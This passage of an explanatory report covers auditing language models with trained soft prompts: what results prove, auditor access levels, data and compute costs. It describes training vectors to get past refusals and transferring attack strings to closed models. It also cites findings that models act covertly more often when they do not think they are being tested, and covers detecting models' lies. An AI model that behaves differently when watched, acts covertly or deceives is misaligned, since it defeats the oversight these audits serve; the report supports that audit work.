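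These limits also apply to soft prompts placed before the text, because a prefix can imitate any such prompt. They don't apply in the same form to soft prompts placed after it, because those vectors can draw on the text. In deeper networks, a prefix can change attention in later layers, and Petrov and colleagues only argue that prefixes remain less flexible than fine-tuning. The experiments are also tiny by the standards of commercial models.

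Petrov and colleagues later reached a more favorable conclusion about prompting. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) cites their paper "Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator", whose title means that, with the right prompt, some transformers can come arbitrarily close to any of a wide class of functions. Like the lookup table, this result is about transformers with suitable weights, but an auditor has to work with the weights that the developer's training produced. For a single-layer transformer with fixed weights, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that soft prompts cannot fit certain sets of examples, and not only because they have too few trainable numbers. One such set has just two examples, which share a token.

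Genewein and colleagues give a different reason why their soft prompts couldn't make a network predict a mixture of two coins. In their account, a prompt works like evidence about which task the network is facing. For a network trained on coins of every bias, more flips are evidence for one particular bias. To predict the mixture, the network would have to give weight only to biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and ordinary sequences of flips don't leave it in that state. Soft prompts aren't ordinary sequences, so they might still have worked, but in the experiment they failed even with 25 vectors instead of six.

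If inputs can't teach new skills, a positive result on held-out data is somewhat more convincing, because whatever produced it must already have been in the model. But that may be a simple mechanism that has nothing to do with the ability the auditor cares about. The untrained transformer had learned nothing about coins, yet the right vectors made it predict them well, because a large random network already contains mechanisms that can keep a rough count. This kind of explanation seems far-fetched for a complicated skill such as writing working attack code, but much less so for multiple-choice questions, where the reference model is needed to exclude it.

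### What a failed search establishes

Let L* be the lowest loss that any prompt of k vectors could reach on the task, and L̂ the loss that the auditor's training did reach. Then:

L* ≤ L̂

If L̂ is low, L* must be low too, so one success shows that the behaviour is reachable. If L̂ is high, L* could be anywhere below it. A failed search therefore shows only that this search did not find the behaviour with its settings and budget, and the model may still be capable of it.

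A null result could mean that the model has no hidden ability or that the search failed to find it. An auditor can make the result more informative by first running the same search on models known to have a hidden ability. Suppose the search succeeds on all 20 such models. If its true miss rate were 14% or higher, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can reasonably put the rate below 14%. This estimate applies only to models that hide the ability in ways similar to the test models. Test models trained to show an ability only when given a password may not be similar enough to the model being audited.

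### What does a trained vector mean?

When a search succeeds, the developer will want to know what the vectors made the model do. The words nearest to the vectors may not explain this. For a soft prompt that made Gemma 3 4B answer concisely, *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* lists "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals", a Chinese character for "to intimidate" and a Korean word for "became". None was at all close to its vector.

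Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing them directly with words may mislead. Khashabi and colleagues tried 62 irrelevant texts and found, for each one, a good soft prompt with that text as its nearest words. They suspect that such a prompt exists for any text. If so, a prompt's nearest words are no evidence of what it does.

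Another approach is to get the model to describe the prompt. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) ran the model on the soft prompt and saved the activations at its positions. They then prepared a text with several descriptions of other tasks, followed by a row of placeholders. They ran the model on this text, replaced the activations at the placeholders with the saved ones, and let the model continue. For a prompt trained to sort film reviews, one continuation was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

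Ramati and colleagues trained twelve soft prompts per task on two Llama chat models, using four lengths and three random starts for each length. Better prompts and longer prompts generally led to more accurate descriptions. The researchers left out one of their five tasks because both the prompts and the descriptions were poor.

The method could also help an auditor find out whether a prompt relies on a shortcut in its training data. Ramati and colleagues trained prompts on a dataset where the model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and where certain words happen to go with certain answers. The model tended to overpredict an answer when its description of the prompt included a word that went with that answer, and showed no bias on average when the description included no such word.

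It is less clear how well this works for hidden behaviour. All the tasks were classification tasks, and so were those in the sample descriptions in the text, which must have made the model more likely to describe a classification task. Ramati and colleagues did not test whether editing a description and turning it back into a prompt would change the behaviour accordingly. They also say that the descriptions can't replace the soft prompts.

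The Gemma experiment avoided copying activations by training the four vectors inside phrases such as "Be ___.", in place of a word. This helped most clearly with a prompt that made Gemma answer in Spanish. Gemma described the vectors in Spanish when they were at the front, because the prompt affected the description as well as the answer, but it wrote "Please respond in Spanish." when they were inside a phrase.

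The blog post also uses a tool that breaks the model's activations into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. The typed instruction to be concise activated 532 features in a middle layer. The vectors at the front shared five of them, and the vectors inside a phrase shared 36, including some for brevity and summaries. Even 36 is under 7% of the total, although the model described the prompt perfectly and its output almost matched the target. An accurate description therefore doesn't mean that the vectors work in the same way as the words. The post calls its evidence preliminary.

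A description from any of these methods is a guess until the auditor types it into the model and sees the same behaviour. The same is true of the translations that Kongsomjit and colleagues produced.

### Could an ordinary user get the same behaviour by typing?

Any typed prompt is also a possible soft prompt, since the auditor can set the vectors to the embeddings of its words, but most soft prompts have no typed equivalent. The best soft prompt is therefore at least as good as the best text of the same length, and often better. Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as the whole prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. They found 46,812 different ten-token continuations by varying a single vector instead, and didn't claim to have found them all.

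Users can sometimes match the effect of a soft prompt by typing a longer text. Genewein and colleagues prove that a long enough ordinary sequence will bring an ideal predictor to near-optimal performance on a single task that was part of its training. By this reasoning, a soft prompt that selects a familiar task, such as translation, probably has a typed equivalent. The proof doesn't cover unusual mixtures of tasks, and real models only approximate the ideal predictor. Patel and colleagues think that manual prompts could imitate a small part of what soft prompts do, and that soft prompting is closer to a restricted form of fine-tuning than to clever prompting.

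To find out whether a customer could get the behaviour that a soft prompt produces, the auditor can type in the model's descriptions of the soft prompt, search for words that have the same effect, and have experienced testers try to produce it by hand. These tests should go through the whole product, including its filters. If one works, the auditor has an example that the developer can reproduce. If all fail, the soft prompt is still evidence about the model, but the auditor has no evidence that a customer could get the behaviour.

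That can still matter, because anyone who obtains the weights can train the same vectors. Until then, filters that block typed requests are the only protection, and a better typed attack might get past them. The gap between soft prompts and ordinary use also depends on the product. Petrov and colleagues mention calls for companies to let customers supply trained prefixes, which would give customers even more control than a soft prompt does. Pictures may be another route, since models that accept them also turn the pixels into vectors.

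### What each result allows an auditor to conclude

In this table, "controls passed" means the same procedure failed both with shuffled answers and on a comparable reference model, using the same number of vectors, updates and random starts.

| Claim under audit | Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| "We removed this ability" | A soft prompt works on its training examples only | Some input produces these answers; the vectors may have stored them |
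| "We removed this ability" | A soft prompt works on held-out examples, but also on the reference model | The task doesn't require the ability in question |
| "We removed this ability" | A soft prompt works on held-out examples, controls passed | The model very probably still has the ability, and the claim is false |
| "We removed this ability" | No soft prompt works, and nobody tested the search on models known to hide an ability | This search found nothing; the ability may still be there |
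| "We removed this ability" | No soft prompt works, but the same search succeeded on many such models | An ability hidden in a similar way is unlikely |
| "We deleted this person's record" | Vectors trained on the record reproduce it | None about the deletion |
| "We deleted these records" | Vectors trained on some records recover others that nobody could guess, controls passed | The model still holds at least the recovered records |
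| "Customers can't get this behaviour" | A soft prompt works, but typed text fails | The model can do it; whether a customer can is still open |
| "Customers can't get this behaviour" | Typed text works in the full product | Customers can get it, and the claim is false |
| "We know what this soft prompt does" | The model gives a clear description of it | A guess, until the typed description has the same effect |

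## How much access to the model does each method need?

Before the auditor in the power station case can train anything, the developer has to agree to accept certain inputs and return certain numbers. Each kind of access on the ladder makes further methods possible:

| Access | Auditor sends | Auditor gets back | What becomes possible | What still isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Typed prompts | Written answers | Repeated sampling; word searches that score the answers | Any soft prompt |
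| Token probabilities | Typed prompts and target answers | The probability of each target token | Word searches that follow the loss; the test that recovered deleted postcodes | Any soft prompt |
| The auditor's own embeddings | Vectors, sentences and target answers | Probabilities or the loss | Running a finished soft prompt; training a small one by trial and error | Training a soft prompt of ordinary size at a reasonable cost |
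| Input gradients | The same, and a choice of loss | The loss and the gradient | Soft prompts; word searches guided by gradients | Prefix-tuning, steering |
| Activations | Text or vectors, and any changes to the activations | The model's intermediate numbers | Steering; prefix-tuning, if gradients are available too; getting the model to describe a soft prompt | Fine-tuning |
| Weights | Nothing | A copy of the model | All of the above, and fine-tuning | Testing the filters around the model |

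The order roughly follows how far each kind of access reaches into the model, but a developer doesn't have to grant them in this order. For example, it could return input gradients but keep the activations private, or accept embeddings but return only text.

### Typed text, with and without probabilities

An auditor with only text access can ask the same question many times or use a program to search for prompts and score the answers. Casper and colleagues list programs that use local search, evolutionary algorithms or reinforcement learning, and say that some are competitive against language models. Programs that use gradients tend to find strings that look like nonsense to people, and Casper and colleagues think a black-box search would be very unlikely to find them. An auditor who can run both kinds of search should therefore do so.

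An auditor can also train a string of words against a model whose weights are public, then type it into a closed model. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. The method doesn't work for soft prompts, because their vectors fit only one model's embedding space and an ordinary product has no place to enter them.

Text-only access also makes it expensive to tell whether a prompt has improved. Suppose the model gives the right answer with a probability of 1% after one prompt and 2% after another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 2,300 answers to each prompt. With token probabilities, one run of each is enough. Charnock and colleagues give this reduction in noise as a reason for granting them. (The auditor does have to settle on a wording,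 since "Florence" and "the city of Florence" have separate probabilities.)

The methods an auditor can use depend on which token probabilities the developer returns. If an interface reports only the twenty most likely tokens, the auditor can't look for deleted postcodes among the least likely ones, as Hu and colleagues did. The auditor also can't compute the KL divergence from a reference model, which requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

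### Embeddings without gradients

If the developer accepts the auditor's vectors but returns only the loss, the auditor can still estimate the input gradient by trial and error. The method of finite differences does this for one number at a time:

∂L/∂pᵢ ≈ (L(P + h·eᵢ) − L(P)) / h

P is the soft prompt and pᵢ is its i-th number. L is the average loss on a batch of sentences, h is a small step, and eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The auditor measures the loss for P, then raises each number by h, one at a time, and measures the loss again.

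For ten vectors of length 4,096, finite differences take 40,961 forward runs per update, one for P and one for each of its 40,960 numbers. Over 3,000 updates, the total is about 123 million. If the developer returns gradients, the same training takes 3,000 forward runs and 3,000 backward runs. If every run takes a tenth of a second, training takes ten minutes with gradients and 142 days with finite differences. The developer could spread the runs for each update over many computers, but finite differences would still take about 20,000 times as much computation as gradients.

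Rounding is another problem. In the earlier worked example, one number had a gradient entry of 0.8, so raising that number by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.0008. An auditor who receives the loss to two decimal places would usually see no change.

A cheaper method moves all the numbers at once in a random direction u, for example by adding h to some and subtracting it from the others:

ĝ = u · (L(P + h·u) − L(P − h·u)) / 2h

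This takes two forward runs however long the prompt is. The estimate ĝ is right on average, but any single one is mostly noise. With 40,960 numbers, a step along a random direction typically lowers the loss about 200 times less than a step of the same length along the true gradient. Averaging over 100 directions narrows the gap to about 20 times, but takes 200 runs per update, or 600,000 over 3,000 updates. The auditor would probably also need many more updates, because each one lowers the loss less. Casper and colleagues describe query-based estimates in general as inefficient substitutes for gradients that are trivial to get with white-box access.

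The auditor can also reduce the number of runs by training fewer numbers. With one vector instead of ten, finite differences would take 4,097 runs per update. If that vector could move in only 32 directions, they would take 33 runs per update, or 99,000 over 3,000 updates. Tarasov and colleagues stored more text in Gemma when they restricted a vector to 32 directions, but they also trained the directions using gradients. An auditor without gradients would have to guess which directions to use.

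All of these estimates require the model to accept embeddings, because there is no word slightly to one side of "born".

This kind of access is more useful for checking a soft prompt than for training one. A second auditor who receives the trained vectors can run them on held-out questions without gradients to confirm or dispute the first auditor's result.

### Gradients without the weights

An auditor can train a soft prompt without having the weights, because the developer's computers can calculate the input gradient and return it, as in the earlier worked example. Casper and colleagues call this kind of arrangement de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can indirectly run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters.

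The developer has to accept vectors where embeddings enter the model, let the auditor choose the loss, and return the gradient. The choice of loss is easy to overlook in an access agreement. If the developer's system can only compute the log-probability of a target answer, for example, the auditor can't train a prompt to match a reference model's probabilities.

A developer that offers fine-tuning to customers already runs most of the computation needed to train inputs. Fine-tuning also runs the model forward and backward, and extending the backward pass from the first layer to the input vectors is a small extra step. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as a case where outsiders used a process that works on the model's parameters without receiving them. However, Charnock and colleagues warn that returning gradients makes a model easier to reverse-engineer.

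Searches for words also need the embedding of every word in the vocabulary. To estimate how the loss would change if "born" became another word, the program multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two words' embeddings and adds up the results. With 32,000 tokens of 4,096 numbers each, the table of embeddings has about 131 million entries, and it is part of the weights. But the auditor needs only the 32,000 scores for each position in the prompt, which the developer's computers can calculate and return.

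The drawback of this arrangement is that the auditor has to trust the numbers. If a bug makes the gradients wrong, the search will fail, and the auditor may conclude that the model lacks the ability. The auditor can check the gradients by picking a random direction, measuring the loss a small step to either side of the current soft prompt, and comparing the measured slope with the slope the gradient predicts. Each check takes only two forward runs, and a few repetitions should expose any serious error.

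The check can't show that the developer has connected the right model, because a substitute model's losses and gradients would agree with each other just as well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing statistical signatures of the audited model and the deployed one. It also proposes test environments that prevent the developer from observing the tests and training its models to pass them. If an auditor sends the developer training examples for every update, the developer can see exactly which behaviour the auditor is looking for, unless the environment hides the examples.

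### What activations and weights add

An auditor can train and test a soft prompt without seeing any activations, but activations are useful for finding out what the trained vectors do. Ramati and colleagues had to copy activations from one run of the model into another to get the model to describe a soft prompt. Prefix-tuning also requires the ability to change activations, because its trained vectors replace activations in every layer.

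Activations can also show things that the model doesn't write down, such as evaluation awareness. A model with this awareness can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave better in the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview. The model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, while tools that read its activations found signs of such awareness in 6.5%. Apollo Research tests models for AI companies before their release and so has an interest in wider access, but these figures come from Anthropic.

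An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model, run every method on their own computers and keep the tests secret from the developer. They can also be sure that the gradients come from the model they hold. But the weights don't include the filters and instructions around the model, so an auditor who wants to test what customers use also needs access to the product.

### Which version should the developer open?

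"Access to the model" is ambiguous because a developer usually has several versions. In the power station case, the auditor could ask for the full product, the same model with its filters switched off, or a variant with less safety training, often called a helpful-only model.

The auditor should type text into the full product and train soft prompts directly on the model inside it. Soft prompts are vectors, so a filter for typed questions can't process them, and a filter on the answers blocks the gradient needed to train them.

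To test the claim that the developer removed the ability, the auditor needs the production model with the filters off. If a soft prompt brings out the instructions on held-out questions and the controls reveal no problems, the developer can't reply that the auditor tested a different model, because the weights are the same as in the model customers use. If the product sends different questions to different models, the auditor also needs to know which model gets which questions. Brundage and colleagues include these routing rules in their list of what companies may need to disclose.

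A helpful-only model is useful when an auditor relies on typed questions. Because refusals no longer interfere, a wrong answer is more likely to mean that the model doesn't know. Brundage and colleagues recommend such variants for working out the worst case if the safeguards fail. But the variant has different weights from the production model. If the developer made it from an early version and removed the power station knowledge only from the production model, the helpful-only model will still give the instructions, which doesn't show whether the removal worked. The auditor should therefore ask when in training the two versions separated.

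Auditors have less need for a helpful-only model when they use soft prompts, because they can train the vectors to get past refusals. Schwinn and colleagues did this by training towards "Sure, the answer is". A helpful-only model is still valuable for testing the search first, if it is known to have the ability the auditor is looking for.

The control that shuffles the answer key requires no second model, but the control that compares the production model with an earlier checkpoint or a retrained copy requires access to the embeddings and gradients of both. Charnock et al. and Brundage et al. both include checkpoints in their lowest level of access, but an auditor at that level can't train vectors on them.

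Finally, the model may change during the audit. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly in the 20 business days before its release, so evaluators may end up testing a version that differs too much from the one customers get. The auditor can run the finished vectors on the released version, which only has to accept embeddings. If they still work, the finding holds for that version too. If they don't, the auditor has to train them again, because a small change in the weights might disable one particular set of vectors without removing the ability.

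### Where four published schemes put input gradients

Several groups have proposed levels of access for auditors, but they disagree about which level should include gradients. None of them designed these levels with soft prompts in mind.

Casper and colleagues come closest to describing the access a soft prompt needs. They list input embeddings under grey-box access. In their table of methods, gradient-based attacks become possible at the next level, de facto white-box access. An auditor with that access could therefore train a soft prompt without holding the weights.

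Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, use the same names for the levels but describe gradient analysis as "grey to light-grey-box". They have other uses of gradients in mind, such as finding hidden triggers or working out which parts of an input influenced a decision. Even so, an agreement that promises "grey-box access" would include gradients by their definition but not by that of Casper and colleagues. An agreement that explicitly mentions gradients would be safer.

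Cen and Alur compare four things a developer could give an auditor access to: the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model. For the trained model, they distinguish between black-box access, token probabilities, fine-tuning and the weights. They have no separate category for input gradients. An auditor with the weights could compute these gradients, but the method needs much less access than that.

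Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. At Access Level 1, evaluators can send text to the model, use checkpoints and helpful-only variants, read the model's written reasoning, and switch the filters on or off. Level 2 adds token probabilities, control over how the model picks its tokens, the filters' responses, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. Level 3 adds full access to activations, gradients and the scores behind the probabilities, and fine-tuning with a loss function the evaluator chooses.

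An auditor who wants to train a soft prompt therefore needs Level 3 access, which the paper says nobody has tried on a closed model. Even Level 3 may not be enough. Charnock and colleagues class input embeddings as grey-box access, but they describe only the ability to observe how the model encodes an input. Seeing the embedding of "born" doesn't let the auditor submit a different vector in its place. The lists of what each level includes also omit embeddings.

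In this scheme, an evaluator can fine-tune the model at Level 2 but needs Level 3 to get gradients, even though using gradients to train an input leaves the model's weights unchanged. Charnock and colleagues ordered the levels by current practice and the risk of leaks, not by how much each method changes the model. Fine-tuning comes first because some developers already sell it as a service.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The levels cover the whole company, including its documents and staff as well as access to the model. AAL-1 gives the auditor text access to several versions of the model, the scores behind the token probabilities, and a way to switch the filters on and off. AAL-2 adds grey-box access, and AAL-3 adds white-box access to all of the company's models. At AAL-4, the auditor can also inspect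 the weights and relies on records that the company can't secretly alter.

The table of these levels doesn't mention gradients. An appendix lists them with embeddings under "Model internals", but doesn't assign them to a level. If AAL-2 includes gradients, auditors could soon be training soft prompts, since Brundage and colleagues expected that level to be practical by the middle of 2026. If gradients belong to AAL-3, auditors would have to wait longer, because Brundage and colleagues consider that level uncertain, and possible in early 2027 at best. AAL-3 also involves several years of continuous monitoring, which is much more than an auditor needs to train ten vectors on one model.

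| Scheme | Token probabilities | The auditor's own embeddings | Input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Grey-box | Grey-box, which includes input embeddings | De facto white-box |
| Cen and Alur | A tier above black-box | No tier | No tier |
| Charnock and colleagues | Level 2 | At no level; observing embeddings counts as grey-box | Level 3 |
| Brundage and colleagues | AAL-1 | Listed as model internals, without a level | Listed as model internals, without a level |

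Advocates of deeper access don't always ask for gradients. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's raw reasoning, fine-tuning, variants with fewer safeguards, and activations, but it doesn't list gradients. It also proposes that outside evaluators get whatever kinds of access the company's own evaluators relied on, which could include gradients, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary.

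### The case for queries alone

Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, and that it has advantages over deeper access. It exposes few trade secrets. The same test works on models with different structures, so a regulator can standardise it and doesn't need specialists for each model. They compare a black-box audit to crash-testing a car without taking it apart.

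Soft prompts lack several of these advantages. The auditor has to train new vectors for every model, and the developer has to build a way to feed them into the model.

But Cen and Alur are arguing for a minimum level of access. They accept that black-box audits have blind spots and that auditors often need more. To decide how much more, they suggest treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, as a court does, and asks what evidence would overturn it. If the auditor presumes that the developer removed the ability, a successful soft prompt that passes the controls can overturn that presumption, but refusals to typed questions can't. If the auditor presumes that the ability is still there, the developer has to show that it's gone, and a list of refusals is far too weak to do that.

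Cen and Alur also say that black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is doubtful for recent models because they can show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the effect of this awareness on OpenAI's o3 by editing the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

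This is a good argument for more than ordinary text access, but not particularly for soft prompts. A soft prompt can show that some input makes the model act covertly. But because the vector is trained to produce bad behaviour, it can't show what the model does on its own when it believes nobody is testing it, which is the worry here.

### An audit that didn't need the weights

The strongest recent evidence for auditing with queries alone comes from medicine. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, audit small networks that predict whether a patient with bleeding around the brain will die within a month. Liu and Yang trained the networks on simulated patients, so they knew what each one should have learned. They planted a relationship in some networks, such as a risk that rises once a certain laboratory value passes 6, and used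 networks without one as controls.

Astra worked under three conditions: reading the weights in its prompt without tools, running code with access to the weights, and running code that could only query the network for predictions. Without tools, it did well on networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. With code, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on the controls. The runs that used only predictions were as accurate as those that used the weights.

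Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, about 4% of the patients. Astra found this group in all six runs, three with access to the weights and three without. In six runs on a network trained on correct records, it raised one false alarm, during a run with the weights. A simple script that used only predictions also found the group, taking under a second, but it put the age limit at 70, and the people who wrote it knew what kind of group to look for.

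Liu and Yang conclude that computation mattered for these audits and access to the weights did not. This seems right for their networks, the largest of which had 20 inputs, all of them numbers with a known meaning and range. An auditor who can request predictions can estimate that network's whole input gradient by finite differences with 21 of them, so seeing the weights saves very little work. The same method needs 40,961 forward runs for the ten-vector soft prompt, which contains more numbers than that network has weights.

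The black-box condition also gave more access than its name suggests. The code could send any numbers to the network and got back its exact output, before any rounding to a yes or no. To give equivalent access to a language model, a developer would have to accept the auditor's own embeddings and return token probabilities, which is more access than any chatbot user has.

Nobody had trained these networks to hide anything, either. Liu and Yang caution that their results may not carry over to real clinical data, other kinds of model or problems of an unknown form. They also discuss a similar study by Nusrat and Nusrat, in which a language model audited small radiotherapy-planning networks. In that study, asking for a limited number of predictions without any tools worked less well than reading the weights. Liu and Yang's explanation is that the outcome depends on how many queries and how much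 computation the auditor can use.

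## What data, computing power and time does the auditor need besides?

An auditor who can submit embeddings and receive gradients still needs examples to train on, and the choice of examples limits what the result can prove. Each kind of data supports a different conclusion:

| Data | Use | What the auditor can't conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the target behaviour | Training the vectors | Anything, because there is no loss to lower |
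| Held-out examples | Testing the finished vectors | That the answers came from the model and not from the vectors |
| The records said to be deleted | Targets and test items in a deletion audit | That these particular records are still in the model |
| A reference model without the ability or the records | Repeating the procedure where it should fail | That the result depends on what the audited model learned |
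| A model known to have the ability or the records | Repeating the procedure where it should succeed | That a failed search means anything |
| Facts about the training data | Checking the reference models and the test items | That the audited model could have learned the behaviour, or that the reference model couldn't |

The number of held-out examples the auditor needs depends on how easy the answers are to guess. With four-option questions, a model that knows nothing gets 25% right. The auditor needs about 330 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of telling 35% from 25% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 1,250 to tell 30% from 25%. With random postcodes like those of Hu and colleagues, a few exact answers would be enough.

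Deleted records can be hard to obtain, because a developer may not have kept a copy after honouring an erasure request. The people who asked for erasure can supply their own details, but an audit may need hundreds of records. A developer could plan for this by adding invented people with random details to the training data, then unlearning half of them together with the real people who asked for erasure. The auditor could then test on the invented people without seeing anyone's personal data. This works only if the developer treats the invented and real records the same way, which the auditor would have to check.

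Knowing what was in the training data helps the auditor explain a positive result. Suppose a customer's phone number was in a deleted file and also on a web page that stayed in the training data. The model may still produce the number even if the developer removed all of the file's influence, and an auditor who doesn't know about the page will conclude that the unlearning failed.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of disclosure about training data. At the lowest, the developer lists the topics and sources it excluded and the dual-use topics it kept (those with both harmless and harmful uses). The middle level adds the share of dual-use material and an estimate of how much got past the filters. The highest includes a detailed breakdown of the datasets and controlled searches of them. An auditor would need those searches to look up a particular record. In January 2026, they knew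 of no leading AI company that had given outside evaluators more than the lowest level of disclosure.

### Inferring the training data from a checkpoint

If the developer won't share its training data, an auditor can sometimes infer what was in it by comparing the finished model with an earlier checkpoint. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, did this to infer whether a given problem had been in the training set. They studied training in which the model attempts problems, a program marks the answers, and successful answers become more likely.

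For each problem, the method samples eight answers from the finished model and eight from the checkpoint, and calculates how often each model is right. It also compares the probabilities that the two models give to the tokens in the finished model's answers. A classifier trained on problems of known status combines these measurements into a score. The method requires the checkpoint, token probabilities from both models, labelled examples and a program to mark answers, but no gradients.

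The method reached an AUC of 0.71 to 0.84 on two Qwen models and two training algorithms. AUC is the chance that a random training problem gets a higher score than a random problem from outside the training set, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Older methods, which look for text to which the model assigns unusually high probability, reached 0.65 at best. They are poorly suited to this training because it has no fixed text for the model to memorise.

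When Liu and colleagues allowed only one false alarm per 1,000 problems outside the training data, they detected between 7% and 15% of the training problems. That could still help someone who owns 1,000 problems and suspects a developer of using them. The method should flag about one problem if the developer used none of them, and roughly 70 to 150 if it used them all.

The method failed on problems that both models always solved (AUC between 0.49 and 0.55), because training had changed almost nothing there for the comparison to detect. The auditor also needs labelled examples. An auditor without any can train a substitute model on public problems, but one training run took Liu and colleagues about 18 hours on four Nvidia H100 graphics cards. A classifier built on such a substitute also transferred poorly when the developer had used a different training algorithm.

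### Can more data make up for less access?

A developer may be willing to allow more queries but not deeper access, so it matters whether extra queries can make up for shallower access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, offer a way to measure this. They simulate the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever information the access allows and estimates some property of the audited model.

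They vary three resources. Access (ℓ) runs from the model's answer alone, through its raw scores or token probabilities, to its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Data (n) is the number of queries. Compute (p) is the number of trained parameters in the probe, so it doesn't measure the time spent running the audited model. For each combination they record:

P(ℓ, n, p) = the best score of any probe design they tried with these resources

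Combinations with the same P form a level curve. An auditor can trade access for queries if a curve connects little access and many queries with more access and fewer queries, but not if extra queries leave P unchanged. Another kind of probe might do better with the same resources, so P is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

Goyal and colleagues tried this on three tasks. AUROC in the table is the same measure as AUC.

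| Task | Models audited | Deeper access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Lowers the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Lowers it by 0.04 to 0.10, if the probe is large enough | Lowers it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Adds about 0.19 AUROC in total | Helps up to about 100 per model | Rarely helps |
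| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights | The first hidden layer adds 0.13 AUROC, each later one 0.01 or less | Adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

The gap in the fairness task is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. The main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

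In the second task, the dishonest developer picks a similar input for which the model gives the opposite answer. A yes or no alone contains no trace of the swap. Probes that saw only these answers stayed at about 0.50 however many queries they had, so data could not replace access at all in this task.

The lie-detection tests used transcripts in which a model, instructed either to be honest or to deceive, judged whether statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. With 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC was 0.86 with the text alone, 0.90 with token probabilities but no hidden layers, and 0.98 with one hidden layer. With one hidden layer and only 100 transcripts, it was 0.92. These scores measure ranking, not the percentage of replies labelled correctly.

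On average, adding one hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than adding 2,900 transcripts did. But for Mistral, the smallest of the four models, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.88, while 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.85. An access rule based on tests of one model may be wrong for another.

These results also depend on the kind of lie. With all the data and access, the AUROC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie used for training but only 0.67 on others, such as falsely claiming not to know the answer to a dangerous question. When models lied by choosing a wrong answer to such a question, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Probes that read hidden layers did slightly worse on new kinds of lie, on average, when trained on more transcripts. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction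 to lie. An auditor rarely knows in advance how a model will lie, so the AUROC in practice will probably be closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

Charnock and colleagues doubt that different aspects of access can replace one another. They give the example of hidden triggers, which are very hard to find from outputs even with the full training data. The swapped answers support their view, while the fairness task shows that some audits need little access.

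The study used probes that read activations and didn't test trained inputs, gradients or access to weights. The small benefit it found from deeper hidden layers is therefore no reason to refuse gradients to an auditor who wants to train a soft prompt. The same framework could test how much access helps with trained inputs if the levels of access were text, token probabilities, embeddings and gradients, and the score measured how well the auditor separates models with a hidden ability from controls. According to the earlier arithmetic, an auditor who replaces gradients with finite differences needs about 20,000 times as much computation for ten vectors.

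### The cost of the computation

A forward run takes about two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradient for the input takes about two more. Ordinary training takes another two to compute the gradient for the weights, but an auditor of a fixed model can skip these, leaving four operations out of six, or 67%. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* gives the same percentage for LoRA, which also leaves the original weights frozen.

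The cost of training one soft prompt is therefore roughly:

operations ≈ 4 × weights × tokens per update × updates

For a model with 7 billion weights, 100 tokens per update and 3,000 updates, the total is 4 × 7×10⁹ × 100 × 3,000, or about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations. The figures below are calculated, not measured, and assume a graphics card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Job | Operations | Time on one card |
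|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, one example of 100 tokens per update | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 84 seconds |
| The same model, 32 examples per update | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 45 minutes |
| 1 trillion weights, 32 examples per update | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 107 hours |
| The same large model, 120 runs | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 12,800 hours |

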